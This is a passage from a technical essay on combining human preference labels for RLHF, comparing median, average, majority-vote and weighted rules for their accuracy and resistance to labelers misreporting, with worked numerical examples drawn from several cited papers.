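The margin version pushes the two responses' scores further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled version gives a label of 3 three times the weight of a label of 1. On RewardBench, the regular and margin versions both scored 91.5%, and the scaled version scored 92.7%. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness scores, the regular, margin and scaled versions scored 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. Using preference strength as a weight seems to help a little, and using it as a margin seems to help less. The differences are small, though, and HelpSteer3-Preference later stopped using RewardBench because the best models score above 95% and some of its tasks contain clues unrelated to quality.

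The evidence for language models trained directly on preference strength is similar. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, added a margin proportional to strength to DPO and trained on 36,299 comparisons from HelpSteer3. A separate reward model judged the answers on 800 test prompts. A 1-billion-parameter model won 50.6% of the time against ordinary DPO, which is no measurable difference, and an 8-billion-parameter model won 54.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.4% to 58.2%). Their best method reached 65.3%, but it also adjusts for answer length and learns a separate scale for each prompt, so that figure does not measure the value of strength alone.

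In the same paper, the researchers audited whether strong labels in HelpSteer3 are more reliable than weak ones. They set aside one label on a comparison. If the remaining labels agreed on the better answer, the researchers averaged those labels' strengths and checked whether the label they had set aside favoured the same answer.

| Average strength of the other labels | Labels set aside | Share that agreed |
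|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement rises with strength, but HelpSteer's filter guarantees most of this. The reported counts are consistent with exactly three kept labels per comparison, on 2,349 unanimous panels and 118 split ones. A unanimous panel supplies three labels that each agree with the other two, while a split panel supplies only its dissenting label, because the remaining two agree only when that label is set aside. That gives 3 × 2,349 + 118 = 7,165 labels, the number in the audit, of which 118 disagree.

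The filter allows a split only between −1s and 1s, so the other two labels on a split panel always have an average strength of 1. All 118 disagreements therefore fall in the lowest group, and the other two groups had to score 100%. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the 100% figures apply only where the remaining labelers agree, and that the audit doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced. A fairer test would use the unfiltered labels, which could include one −3 and two 3s on the same panel.

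The grades may also mean different things to different groups of labelers. In HelpSteer3's general, science and coding comparisons, labels cluster around −2 and 2, while in the multilingual ones they cluster around 0. A different company supplied the multilingual labelers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained people to use the scale differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Taking the median would not remove a difference in how groups use the scale, because a median preserves any habit that the whole panel shares.

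### The missing test of median labels

Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align*, use a median inside a longer calculation. The method, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, converts each graded label to a range between 0 and 1. "A is slightly better", for example, becomes 0.6 to 0.8 with a centre of 0.7. It then looks for a consensus:

1. Take the median of the labelers' ranges as a first estimate.
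2. Measure each label's squared distance from the estimate.
3. Give distant labels less weight, and very distant ones none.
4. Take the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose three labelers find A slightly better and two find B clearly better, with centres of 0.7 and 0.1. The median is 0.7. What counts as distant depends on the median absolute deviation of the squared distances, which is zero here because most of the labels equal the estimate. The two dissenting labels therefore get no weight, and the consensus stays at the median. This will happen often on small panels with few grades.

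The method ranks labelers by how close they are to the consensus, then averages their original labels with weights that depend on rank, so dissenters regain some influence. It combines the results for separate criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, into one number and uses that number as a soft target in DPO. Pan and colleagues report better accuracy than other versions of DPO and other aggregation methods on data that includes MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But the labels, weights and loss all differ from those in ordinary DPO, so comparing the two cannot show how much the median contributes.

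None of these experiments compares a reward model trained on median graded labels with one trained on averages or majority votes from the same panels. Hao and Duan simulate a median of reported probabilities, but they do so to study labelers who misreport. The tests of majority vote also apply to the median of binary labels, because the two are identical. They don't show whether the preference strength in a graded median improves training.

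The individual labels that Zhang and colleagues released for HelpSteer2 could be used to test the median directly. A developer could train the same model on the average, the median, the majority vote and HelpSteer's label for each comparison, keeping the contested comparisons in the data. The loss would have to use the strength of the labels, as a target or a weight, because with the regular Bradley-Terry loss the median and the majority vote would give identical training data whenever the number of annotators is odd and none of them marks a tie.

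## Can a labeler gain by exaggerating when the median is used?

Suppose five labelers report the probability that answer A is better than answer B, and their honest reports are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.56, which the first labeler thinks is too high. If they report 0 instead of 0.2, they lower the average to 0.52, closer to their own view. The median is 0.6 either way, because both 0 and 0.2 are below the middle report.

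Under averaging, the other labelers also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose all five keep adjusting their reports until nobody can bring the average any closer to their own view. The first two end up reporting 0 and the other three report 1, so the average is 0.6. The developer asked for probabilities but in effect received votes, which don't show how sure anyone was. Hao and Duan mention similar behaviour in other settings, such as users who rate something 0 or 10 out of 10 to pull the overall rating their way, and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast.

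### Labelers who want a result close to their own view

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules are strategyproof when people have single-peaked preferences. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite point on a line and, of any two points on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one.

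The median is strategyproof for such people, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives a short argument for why. Applied to the labeler at 0.2, the argument is that any report up to 0.6 leaves the median at 0.6, while a higher report raises it, to 0.65 if they report 0.65 and to 0.7 if they report 0.8. No report lowers the median, so reporting honestly is at least as good for them as lying. The same reasoning in reverse covers the labelers at 0.7 and 0.9, and the labeler at 0.6 already has the result they want. None of them needs to know or guess what the others will report.

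Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, state the condition formally. For any misreport by one person, one of these must hold:

result after the lie ≥ honest result ≥ that person's favourite point

result after the lie ≤ honest result ≤ that person's favourite point

A labeler who lies either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from their true label, on the same side as before. This depends only on the order of the labels, so it holds for graded labels as well as probabilities.

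Any rule that picks a fixed position in the sorted reports is strategyproof, whether that is the median, the lowest or the highest. As *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates Moulin's theorem, a rule that treats all n people alike and never picks a result when everyone prefers some other one is strategyproof exactly when it is the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed extra reports, which economists call phantom votes. With five labelers, two phantoms at 0 and two at 1 cancel out and give the ordinary median, while four phantoms at 0 give the lowest report.

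Spacing the phantoms evenly, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, gives a rule that Jennings and colleagues call the uniform median. When every report is 0 or 1, it returns the share of ones, just as an average would. It also partly reflects the minority's reports. If three labelers report 0.9 and two report 0.1, the ordinary median is 0.9, the average is 0.58 and the uniform median is 0.6. A developer who wants something close to an average, without giving labelers a reason to exaggerate, could use this rule.

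Small changes to the median can give labelers a reason to exaggerate again. If the labeler at 0.9 drops out, the remaining reports are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and the midpoint of the middle two is 0.5. The labeler at 0.4 can now report 0.2, which moves the midpoint to 0.4, where they want it. The lower median avoids this problem because it is a fixed position in the sorted order. A trimmed average that drops the highest and lowest reports gives 0.57 with all five labelers, and the labeler at 0.4 can bring that down to 0.5 by reporting 0.

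### The label a labeler wants and the label they believe

Under Moulin's theorem, a labeler can't gain by misreporting the result they want, but that result may differ from what they believe. Suppose the labeler at 0.6 thinks A is probably better and wants the model to favour A as strongly as possible, so their favourite point is 1. If they report 1 instead of 0.6, the median rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the average from 0.56 to 0.64. The median moves slightly further than the average, though this labeler could not push it past 0.7.

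With graded labels, a labeler who finds A slightly better may still want the reward model to learn a large gap, perhaps because they expect other labelers to overlook the difference on similar prompts. The median gives them no reason to hide that they want a large gap, but it doesn't make them report the small difference they see. It gives labelers a reason to report their true judgment only when they want the combined label to match it.

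### Labelers who want influence

Hao and Duan reach the opposite conclusion, that a labeler in their model can gain by misreporting when the median is used. Their model has T rounds, perhaps one a week. In each round, the developer generates two answers to each of several new prompts and asks N labelers for the probability that the first answer is better. The developer combines the reports, trains the language model on the result with DPO, and releases it. Customers' experience then reveals which answer was better, coded 1 or 0.

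Labelers in this model try to maximise their total weight over all rounds. Plain averaging gives every labeler the same weight, while the median gives all the weight for a comparison to the labeler whose report the developer adopts.

In the example, the labeler at 0.2 gets no weight by reporting honestly, because the median is 0.6. If they report 0.6 instead, they tie with the labeler at 0.6 and have an equal chance of being the one the developer adopts. The labelers at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 have the same reason to move to 0.6. Once all five report the same number, anyone who reports a different one loses all their weight, because they can no longer be the median. Hao and Duan conclude that in equilibrium every labeler reports the same number, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the five could settle on 0.95 even though none of them believes it.

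The two results are compatible because they assume labelers with different goals. When the labeler at 0.2 reports 0.6, the combined probability stays at 0.6, so a labeler who cares about that probability gains nothing. A labeler who cares about their own weight gains a chance of having their report adopted, but does so by moving towards the middle rather than by exaggerating.

Total weight is an odd measure of influence, because Hao and Duan introduce their labelers as people who want to pull the result towards their own preference, yet a labeler who insincerely reports 0.6 gets credit for a result they think is wrong. The measure better describes someone whose pay or future work depends on how often their label matches the final one. Such a labeler gains nothing by lying under plain averaging, since every labeler's weight stays the same whatever they report. The median therefore gives labelers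 a reason to lie if they want weight, while averaging does if they want to move the result towards their own preference.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Hao and Duan's other complaint about both rules is that neither learns which labelers are accurate. They measure this by regret, which compares the developer's combined reports with the best single labeler in hindsight:

regret = total squared error of the combined reports − total squared error of the most accurate labeler

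The error in each round is the squared difference between the reported probability and the revealed outcome, averaged over that round's comparisons. Hao and Duan prove that regret can grow in proportion to T under both the average and the median. For example, suppose one of five labelers is always certain and right, and the other four are always certain and wrong. In each round, the average is off by 0.8, which adds 0.64 to the regret, and the median is off by 1, which adds 1. After 100 rounds the regret is 64 for the average and 100 for the median. All five report honestly, so the loss comes from weighting all labelers equally. The proofs also rely on bad cases like this one, and either rule would have far less regret with a panel of similarly accurate people.

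Their remedy is a weighted average in which labelers lose weight when their forecasts are wrong:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × labeler's average squared error in the round)

The constant α sets how fast weights fall. Squared error makes honesty the best policy for a labeler who wants weight. If someone believes the first answer will turn out better with probability p and reports q, their expected squared error is:

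p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. If a labeler believes 0.2, reporting 0.2 gives an expected error of 0.16, exaggerating to 0 gives 0.20, and joining the others at 0.6 gives 0.32.

The developer has to balance two risks in choosing α. If it is too small, bad labelers keep their weight for too long, and if it is too large, the weights overreact to single rounds. Hao and Duan's proof limits the regret to (ln N)/α + 9αT/8, which is smallest when α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T). The regret is then at most:

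3√(T ln N / 2)

This grows with the square root of T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. For five labelers and 100 rounds, α is about 0.12. In the case above, the accurate labeler's share of the total weight would rise from 20% to about 76% after 20 rounds.

The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. For five labelers and 100 rounds, the bound is about 27, or 0.27 per round. That is more than the squared error of 0.25 per round that a developer would get by ignoring the labelers and always predicting 0.5. After 10,000 rounds the bound is about 0.027 per round, but at one round a week that takes more than 190 years. The method may do much better than its bound, as it does in the easy case above.

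The proof of truthfulness also assumes that labelers want to maximise their own weight. Their influence on the combined label depends on their share of the total weight, which also changes with the other labelers' errors, and the proof doesn't cover a labeler who maximises that share. Nor does it cover a labeler who wants the combined label to be close to their own view. That labeler can still exaggerate to move the current round's weighted average, though they lose some weight afterwards unless it is the last round.

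| What the labeler wants | Average of probabilities | Median, odd panel | Hao and Duan's weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A combined probability close to their own | Exaggerating can pay | Honesty is best | Exaggerating can pay, most clearly in the last round |
| As much weight as possible | The report makes no difference | Matching the others pays | Honesty is best |

Hao and Duan tested the three rules in a simulation. The prompts were Reddit posts for a language model to summarise, and each round had 50 comparisons. Over 100 rounds with five labelers, the weights came to reflect each labeler's accuracy. With 100 labelers, regret per round fell towards zero under the weighted average but stayed above zero under the average and the median.

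The researchers generated the labelers' preferences and the correct answers at random, so the simulation cannot show whether real labelers lie or respond to the weights. They don't explain how some labelers came to be more accurate than others, although the result depends on it. If every report were an independent random number between 0 and 1, the average of 100 reports would stay near 0.5, with a squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 0.33 for a typical labeler. Over many rounds, the plain average would beat even the best labeler, so its regret would be negative.

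The larger obstacle in practice is that this model assumes the correct answer is revealed after every round, while RLHF exists because nobody can write that answer down. Customers could supply it when their tastes agree. When their tastes differ, the method rewards labelers for predicting what customers will prefer rather than for giving their own judgment.

### Votes that leave nothing to exaggerate

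A labeler can exaggerate a probability or a grade, but a binary label has no room for it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how far this simple fact goes. They assume that each labeler values answers by a linear reward with their own feature weights. Once trained, the model faces many queries, each a prompt with two possible answers, and picks one of them with some probability. A labeler's benefit on one query is:

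(value of first answer − value of second answer) × (probability of first answer − 1/2)

A labeler's total benefit is the average of their benefit on each query. So a labeler who prefers the first answer, even slightly, wants the model to choose it as often as possible.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules called voting by issues. On each query, every labeler's preference counts only as a vote for one answer, and the votes set the probability that the model picks each answer. A rule qualifies if an extra vote for an answer never makes the model less likely to pick it, and if the model always picks an answer that gets every vote. Majority vote qualifies, and so does the average, under which a 3–2 vote makes the model pick the more popular answer 60% of the time.

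Every such rule is provably strategyproof. Suppose the vote is 3–2 for A under averaging, so the model picks A 60% of the time, and one of the two labelers who voted for B values it 5 points more than A. That labeler's benefit is −5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = −0.5. If they switched their vote to A, the model would pick A 80% of the time and their benefit would fall to −1.5. They can't push harder for B because they have only one vote. Since the total benefit is an average over separate queries, and a vote on one query doesn't affect the others, voting honestly on every query is best overall.

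Whether the average is strategyproof therefore depends on what the developer averages. In the opening example, counting each report above 0.5 as a vote for A gives an average label of 0.6, the same average that resulted once everyone had exaggerated as much as they could. Binary labels give every labeler that maximum influence without any exaggeration. But they also count someone who cares a great deal no more than someone who barely cares, which can lower social welfare.

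The result for the average assumes that labelers want the model to pick their preferred answer as often as possible. Suppose the other four labelers all vote for A, and the fifth would like the model to pick A 60% of the time. If the fifth votes honestly for A, the model picks A 100% of the time. Voting for B lowers this to 80%, which is closer to what they want, so they gain by lying. On binary labels, the median is the same as majority vote. Each comparison then has only two possible results, and a labeler can do no better than vote for the one they prefer. The median is therefore strategyproof on binary labels for a wider range of labelers than the average.

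### Ordinary RLHF and noisy labels

Ordinary RLHF pools binary labels without recording who gave them, so it resembles the averaging rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resemblance is close under their assumptions. If the training comparisons have the same distribution as the queries the model later faces, a model trained on pooled labels gives every labeler the same expected benefit as a procedure that picks a random labeler for each query and follows that person's choice.

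This holds even if the reward model cannot fit the vote on every comparison. At the best fit, the predicted shares and the labelers' actual shares have the same average when weighted by each comparison's feature differences. Labelers' benefits depend on the same features, so the errors on individual comparisons cancel out in the total.

If labelers always choose the answer they value more, the random labeler's choice is that person's vote. Pooled RLHF then becomes voting by issues, with the votes on each query averaged, and is strategyproof. If each labeler also supplies the same share of the labels on every kind of query, it is equivalent to letting one randomly chosen person decide everything.

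Real labelers are less consistent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that labelers can again gain by exaggerating if their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A labeler who values A about 0.41 points more than B would, answering honestly, choose A 60% of the time. By always choosing A, they raise their contribution to the pooled share from 0.6 to 1, which adds 0.08 to the average of a five-person panel. Each label is still only 0 or 1, but over repeated comparisons the labeler can act as if their preference were stronger than it is.

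Whether consistently choosing A counts as lying depends on why the labeler would otherwise sometimes choose B. If they choose B 40% of the time by accident, choosing A consistently means making fewer mistakes, and a developer would welcome it. If they are torn between the answers, choosing A consistently overstates their preference and gives them more influence than equally torn labelers whose choices vary.

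The gap between noisy RLHF and the strategyproof rule shrinks quickly as labelers become more decisive. Wojtowicz and colleagues bound the gap by a quantity that falls exponentially with the difference in value between the two answers in each labeler's closest comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each labeler's term in the bound is proportional to the odds that they choose the wrong answer in that comparison. These odds are about 0.05 for a labeler who is right 95% of the time and 0.67 for one who is right 60% of the time. Since most large datasets contain some near-ties, the bound probably gives little assurance for real labels.

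### Gains across several answers

If labelers can only say which of two answers is better, they can't gain by exaggerating on that comparison, but they can still misreport one comparison to affect another. In the earlier example with pooled labels, three of five labelers ranked the answers A, B, C and the other two ranked them B, C, A. B had the highest Borda count, at 1.4 against 1.2 for A. If one of the three who prefer A says that C is better than B, B's count drops to 1.2, level with A's. If a second one does the same, A wins.

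This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the trained model picks between two answers with the probability the reward model predicts. Under that assumption, lying hurts the labeler because it makes C more common and B less common while A's total stays the same. But when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak, the language model almost always writes the answer with the highest score, so the labeler can gain by lying.

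Median rankings are open to similar lies. Suppose five labelers rank the answers as follows:

- two rank A, B, C
- one ranks C, A, B
- one ranks B, C, A
- one ranks B, A, C

A beats each rival by three votes to two, so the Kemeny ranking puts A first. If the last labeler reports B, C, A instead, C beats A by three to two and the majorities form a cycle. The rankings A, B, C and B, C, A now tie for the smallest total distance, and a random tie-break gives this labeler's favourite, B, an even chance of coming first.

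The lie works because it creates a cycle. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* proves that choosing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof as long as one exists both before and after the misreport. A labeler who prefers B to A can't replace A with B as the winner by lying, because B would need a majority over A and the labeler's honest vote already counts for B.

A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite from the 1970s applies when voters can hold any ranking of three or more options. It shows that any rule that always picks a single winner, and under which every option can win, can be manipulated unless one voter always decides. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that this limit also applies to rules learned by neural networks. It suggests measuring how often misreports by small groups succeed, and training the rules to resist them. A developer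 could run the same check on an RLHF dataset by changing a few people's labels, retraining the reward model, and seeing whether the new scores suit those people better.

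## Can the median be taken over whole reward functions?

A reward function scores every possible answer, so a developer can't sort several labelers' reward functions the way they sort five labels. A linear reward is easier because it is a list of weights, one per feature. For each feature, the developer can sort the labelers' weights and take the middle one. The resulting list is the coordinate-wise median.

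For three labelers with weights (3, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1). No labeler has those weights, because the two middle values come from different people.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses this median to discourage labelers from misreporting. In its setup, k labelers each judge n comparisons, and the developer knows who gave each label. Each labeler wants the trained model to give answers that score highly under their own weights. The developer wants high social welfare, which is the average of the labelers' scores for the model's answers.

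### How one labeler can exploit an average

Suppose two labelers have the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Answer A has the features (1/2, 1/2), and answer B has (3/4, 0).

| Weights | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, true weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average of the true scores | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Labeler 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
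| Average with the false weights | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If both labelers are honest, a developer who averages the two rewards trains the model to give A. Labeler 1 can make the model give B instead by pretending to dislike the second feature, which they don't care about. This raises labeler 1's payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers labeler 2's from 1/2 to 0. True social welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

Labelers never write down their weights, so labeler 1 has to lie by choosing answers as someone with the weights (1, −1) would. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that means choosing B over A 68% of the time instead of 56%. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting as a change in the weights behind the labels, rather than in individual labels, so that correcting an accidental choice doesn't count as lying.

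The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the score of the worst-off labeler instead of the average score. Suppose labeler 2 now has the weights (1/2, 1/2), which make A worth 1/2 and B worth 3/8 to them. If both labelers report honestly, the model gives A. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1) instead, A appears to be worth 0 to them, and the model gives B.

Lying can also hurt the other labelers far more than it helps the liar. Suppose four labelers have the weights (1, 0, 0) and a fifth has (0, 1, 0). Answer A has the features (0.99, 0, 0) and B has (0, 0.1, 0.995), so A's average score is 0.792 and B's is 0.02. If the fifth labeler reports (0, 0, 4), putting all the weight on a feature that no labeler values, B's apparent average rises to 0.796 and B is chosen. The fifth labeler gains 0.1, and each of the others loses 0.99.

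This example puts numbers into a construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who use it to show that one labeler can destroy almost all of the available welfare. They calculate a loss close to the highest score that the limits on weights and features allow. However, they add the labelers' scores without dividing by k, so under their own definition of social welfare the loss is only 1/k as large, though still nearly all the welfare available in that example.

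This lie fails under the coordinate-wise median. The five reported weights on the third feature are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, so their median is 0. The combined weights are (1, 0, 0), and the model gives A.

### From labels to a trained model

In practice the developer has to estimate each labeler's weights from a limited number of labels. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, here the weights that make a labeler's choices most probable. It has four steps:

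1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that person's comparisons alone, using the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, large enough that it very probably contains the weights behind the labels.
3. Pick one point from each set and take the coordinate-wise median. Collect the medians from every possible choice of points.
4. For each policy, meaning each rule for choosing answers, find its lowest average score under any of those medians. Train the model to follow the policy whose lowest score is highest.

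Each confidence set is an ellipsoid whose size is roughly proportional to √((d + log(k/δ))/n), where d is the number of features and δ is the accepted chance of error. The ellipsoid is wider in directions where the compared answers differed less, because the labels provide less information about those features.

Suppose there is only one feature, and three labelers' estimated weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, each with a margin of 0.4. The lowest possible median is the middle of the three lower ends (0.4, −0.1 and −0.9), which is −0.1. The highest is the middle of the upper ends (1.2, 0.7 and −0.1), which is 0.7. If the model can set the average level of the feature anywhere from −1 to 1, the method sets it to 0, because a move in either direction might lower the score. With more labels the margin might shrink to 0.1. The possible medians would then run from 0.2 to 0.4, all positive, so the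 method would raise the average level to 1.

This caution depends on where the feature scale has its zero. Comparisons measure only differences between answers, so the developer has to choose the zero point. If the developer numbered the same levels from 1 to 3, then for the first range of medians, −0.1 to 0.7, the method would choose 1, the lowest level, instead of the middle one.

### Features that must vary freely

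The coordinate-wise median fails to be strategyproof for some sets of answers. The labelers with weights (3, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 2) and the earlier answers A (1/2, 1/2) and B (3/4, 0) provide a counterexample. Under the median weights, (1, 1), A scores 1 and B scores 0.75, so the model gives A. The labeler with weights (3, 1) values A at 2 and B at 2.25. If this labeler reports (3, 0) instead, the median weight on the second feature falls from 1 to 0, and the model gives B.

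Moulin's theorem does not rule out this lie, because the labeler wants a particular answer rather than a median weight close to their own. They get that answer by changing the tradeoff between the two features.

Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out such tradeoffs by assumption. Each policy has an average value for each feature, taken over the answers the model gives. They assume that the averages the model can reach form a box, meaning that each feature has a lowest and a highest average and the model can reach any combination within those ranges.

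The two-labeler example does not satisfy this assumption. When A and B are the only answers, the reachable averages lie on the line between (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0). A box containing both answers would also contain (3/4, 1/2), which gives labeler 1 the same score as B and labeler 2 the same score as A, so the two would have nothing to disagree about. The method's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the example that shows why averaging is a problem.

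When the box assumption holds and the estimates are accurate, the model sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, so only the signs of the median weights matter. With an odd number of labelers and no zero weights, the method is therefore a majority vote on whether each feature should be higher or lower.

That makes it a form of voting by issues, the family of rules that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, except that labelers vote on features instead of queries. A labeler who lies about the sign of a weight can only help the side they oppose, and exaggerating the weight's size changes nothing.

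Features of written answers rarely vary so freely. For example, a model cannot make its answers both as brief and as detailed as possible. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also stops the model from moving every feature to an extreme, so the size of the median weight matters as well as its sign.

Suppose two answers have the levels 1 and −1 on a single feature, the starting model gives them equally often, and the penalty weight β is 1. If three labelers have the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5, and the trained model gives the first answer 73% of the time. If the middle labeler acts as if their weight were 2, the median becomes 0.9 and the share rises to 86%. The middle labeler benefits from exaggerating, because their average score under their true weight rises from 0.23 to 0.36. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their guarantee for training without this penalty,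 so it does not apply to ordinary RLHF.

### The 1/k limit

Some restriction is necessary. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without one, the social welfare of any strategyproof method can fall to 1/k of the best possible, even with unlimited labels.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. There is one prompt with m answers, and each answer has its own feature, so a labeler's weights are their scores for the answers. Each labeler gives their favourite answer a score of 1, their second choice 1 − δ, and their j-th choice δ(m − j) for j ≥ 3, where δ is now a tiny number. Any strategyproof way of training the model is then also a strategyproof voting rule. If the rule is deterministic and at least three answers can win, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that one voter always decides the outcome.

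Letting one person decide can select an answer with a much lower average score than another available answer. Suppose labeler 1 decides for a group of five, and labeler 1's favourite answer is everyone else's last choice. The other four share a favourite, which is labeler 1's second choice. With δ = 0.01, labeler 1's favourite has an average score of 0.2, and the others' favourite has an average score of 0.998.

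Choosing the deciding labeler at random doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the five labelers have different favourites but the same second choice. Whoever is chosen picks their own favourite, which is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, so the average is again about 0.2. The shared second choice would average 0.99, but nobody picks it. Gibbard later proved that every strategyproof lottery is a mix of rules that let one voter decide and rules that can only choose between two fixed answers. If there are enough possible answers, the fixed pairs will almost never include the compromise.

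The limit describes the worst case. When everyone agrees, letting one person decide still gives the optimum. If each labeler's scores run from 0 to 1, it always achieves at least 1/k of the optimum, because that person's favourite adds 1 to a total that cannot exceed k.

The box assumption avoids the limit because it leaves out a trade-off that the proof relies on. A model that gives one answer more often must give the others less often, so it cannot raise all the features at once.

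### What a labeler can still gain

If the developer knew every reported weight exactly, the method would be strategyproof under the box assumption. With estimated weights it is only approximately so. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gain of labeler i from misreporting is limited by:

gain ≤ constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Collecting four times as many comparisons from each labeler roughly halves this limit. κᵢ measures how well labeler i's comparisons cover the features that matter for any policy the model might follow. It is large when some policy depends on features that hardly varied in the comparisons. The labeler can't influence κᵢ, because the developer chooses which answers to compare.

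This bound requires good coverage of every policy, because a false report could steer the model towards any of them, whereas bounds of this kind usually require good coverage only of the best policy. If the guarantee is weakened so that honesty only has to be the best choice when everyone else is honest, the comparisons need to cover only the policy that honest reports produce.

A labeler can still gain by exaggerating a weak preference, because the developer may misjudge it. Suppose someone's true weight on a feature is 0.05 and the margin of error is 0.1. Their confidence set includes negative weights, so the method allows that they may want less of the feature. If they choose answers more consistently, as if their weight were 0.5, the whole set is positive. Wojtowicz and colleagues found the same incentive to act decisively in ordinary RLHF. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it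 is harmless here, because the labeler exaggerates a preference they really have, and their bound on lost welfare covers labelers who do this.

### How much welfare the bound allows the method to lose

The bound on lost social welfare has two terms:

loss ≤ c₁ √(d log(k/δ) / k) + c₂ κ* k √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy, using the labeler with the worst coverage. The first term is meant to allow for the difference between the median and the average, and shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second allows for errors in the estimated weights, and shrinks as each labeler judges more comparisons.

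Adding labelers increases the second term, which is multiplied by k. Ignoring the logarithms, a developer who wants to halve both terms needs four times as many labelers and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as many labels in total.

The factor k may come from the proof rather than the method. The proof replaces one labeler's weights at a time and adds up the k possible shifts in the median. But on any one feature, errors in the estimates cannot move the median by more than the largest individual error. The bound also gets worse when the developer adds labelers with identical weights, although extra estimates of the same weights should help.

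On data of a realistic size, the bound is too loose to be of much use. With 1,000 features and 67 comparisons per labeler (the median in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*), √(d/n) is about 3.9, before multiplying by k or the constants. One of the hidden factors also grows exponentially with the largest possible score and is about 150 if scores can reach 5. The method could do much better than the bound, but the theory does not show that it would.

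Pooling information between labelers with similar views would improve the estimates, but it would weaken the argument that labelers have reason to report honestly. The proof assumes that one person's labels affect only that person's confidence set. If pooling lets them affect other people's sets too, a labeler might gain by misreporting to distort those sets.

### When the median and the average disagree

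The first term of the bound relies on a lemma that the coordinate-wise median is close to the average when there are many labelers. The lemma assumes that labelers' weights are independent draws from one distribution without heavy tails. It does not assume that the distribution is symmetric, and the claim is false for skewed distributions. As the number of labelers grows, the sample median approaches the distribution's median and the sample average approaches its mean, and these differ when the distribution is skewed.

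Three labelers might score responses on detail, warmth and humour with the weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so each cares about only one feature. The average weight on each feature is 1/3, and the median is 0. If the model can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1, setting all three to 1 gets a score of 1 from every labeler. But the median weights give every policy a score of 0, so they can't distinguish the best policy from the worst.

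With estimated weights, the pessimistic step leaves every feature at 0, so social welfare is 0 instead of 1. The result is the same with 300 labelers split equally between the three sets of weights, although the bound implies that the loss should shrink.

The outcome is worse when labelers mildly dislike some features. If the weights are instead (1, −0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, 1, −0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 1), two of the three labelers mildly prefer less of each feature, so the median is (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) and the model lowers all three features to −1. Each labeler gets a score of −0.8, while the opposite policy would give each of them 0.8, so the rule violates Pareto optimality. It is still strategyproof here, since no labeler can gain by lying alone, but all three would gain if they agreed to lie together.

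The lemma's proof goes wrong for small distances from the mean. It assumes that well under half of the labelers have a weight at least some distance t from the mean on one side. This is safe when t is large, but in the example with detail, warmth and humour, two thirds of the labelers have a weight exactly 1/3 below the mean on each feature.

Even with symmetry, the lemma would need enough labelers with weights near the middle. If half of all labelers have a weight of 1 on a feature and half have −1, the mean is 0, but the median of an odd panel is always 1 or −1. The failure is harmless in this example because the median and the average of any odd panel have the same sign, so the model moves the feature in the right direction.

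What costs welfare is a difference in sign. If the estimates are accurate, no median weight is zero, and every feature can range from −1 to 1, the loss is exactly:

loss = 2 × the sum of |average weight| over the features where the median and the average have opposite signs

Recruiting more labelers from the same population doesn't reduce this loss if the population's median and average have opposite signs. This can happen when a minority has strong preferences and the majority has mild opposing ones. A developer could estimate the loss by fitting each labeler's weights and comparing the median with the average for each feature.

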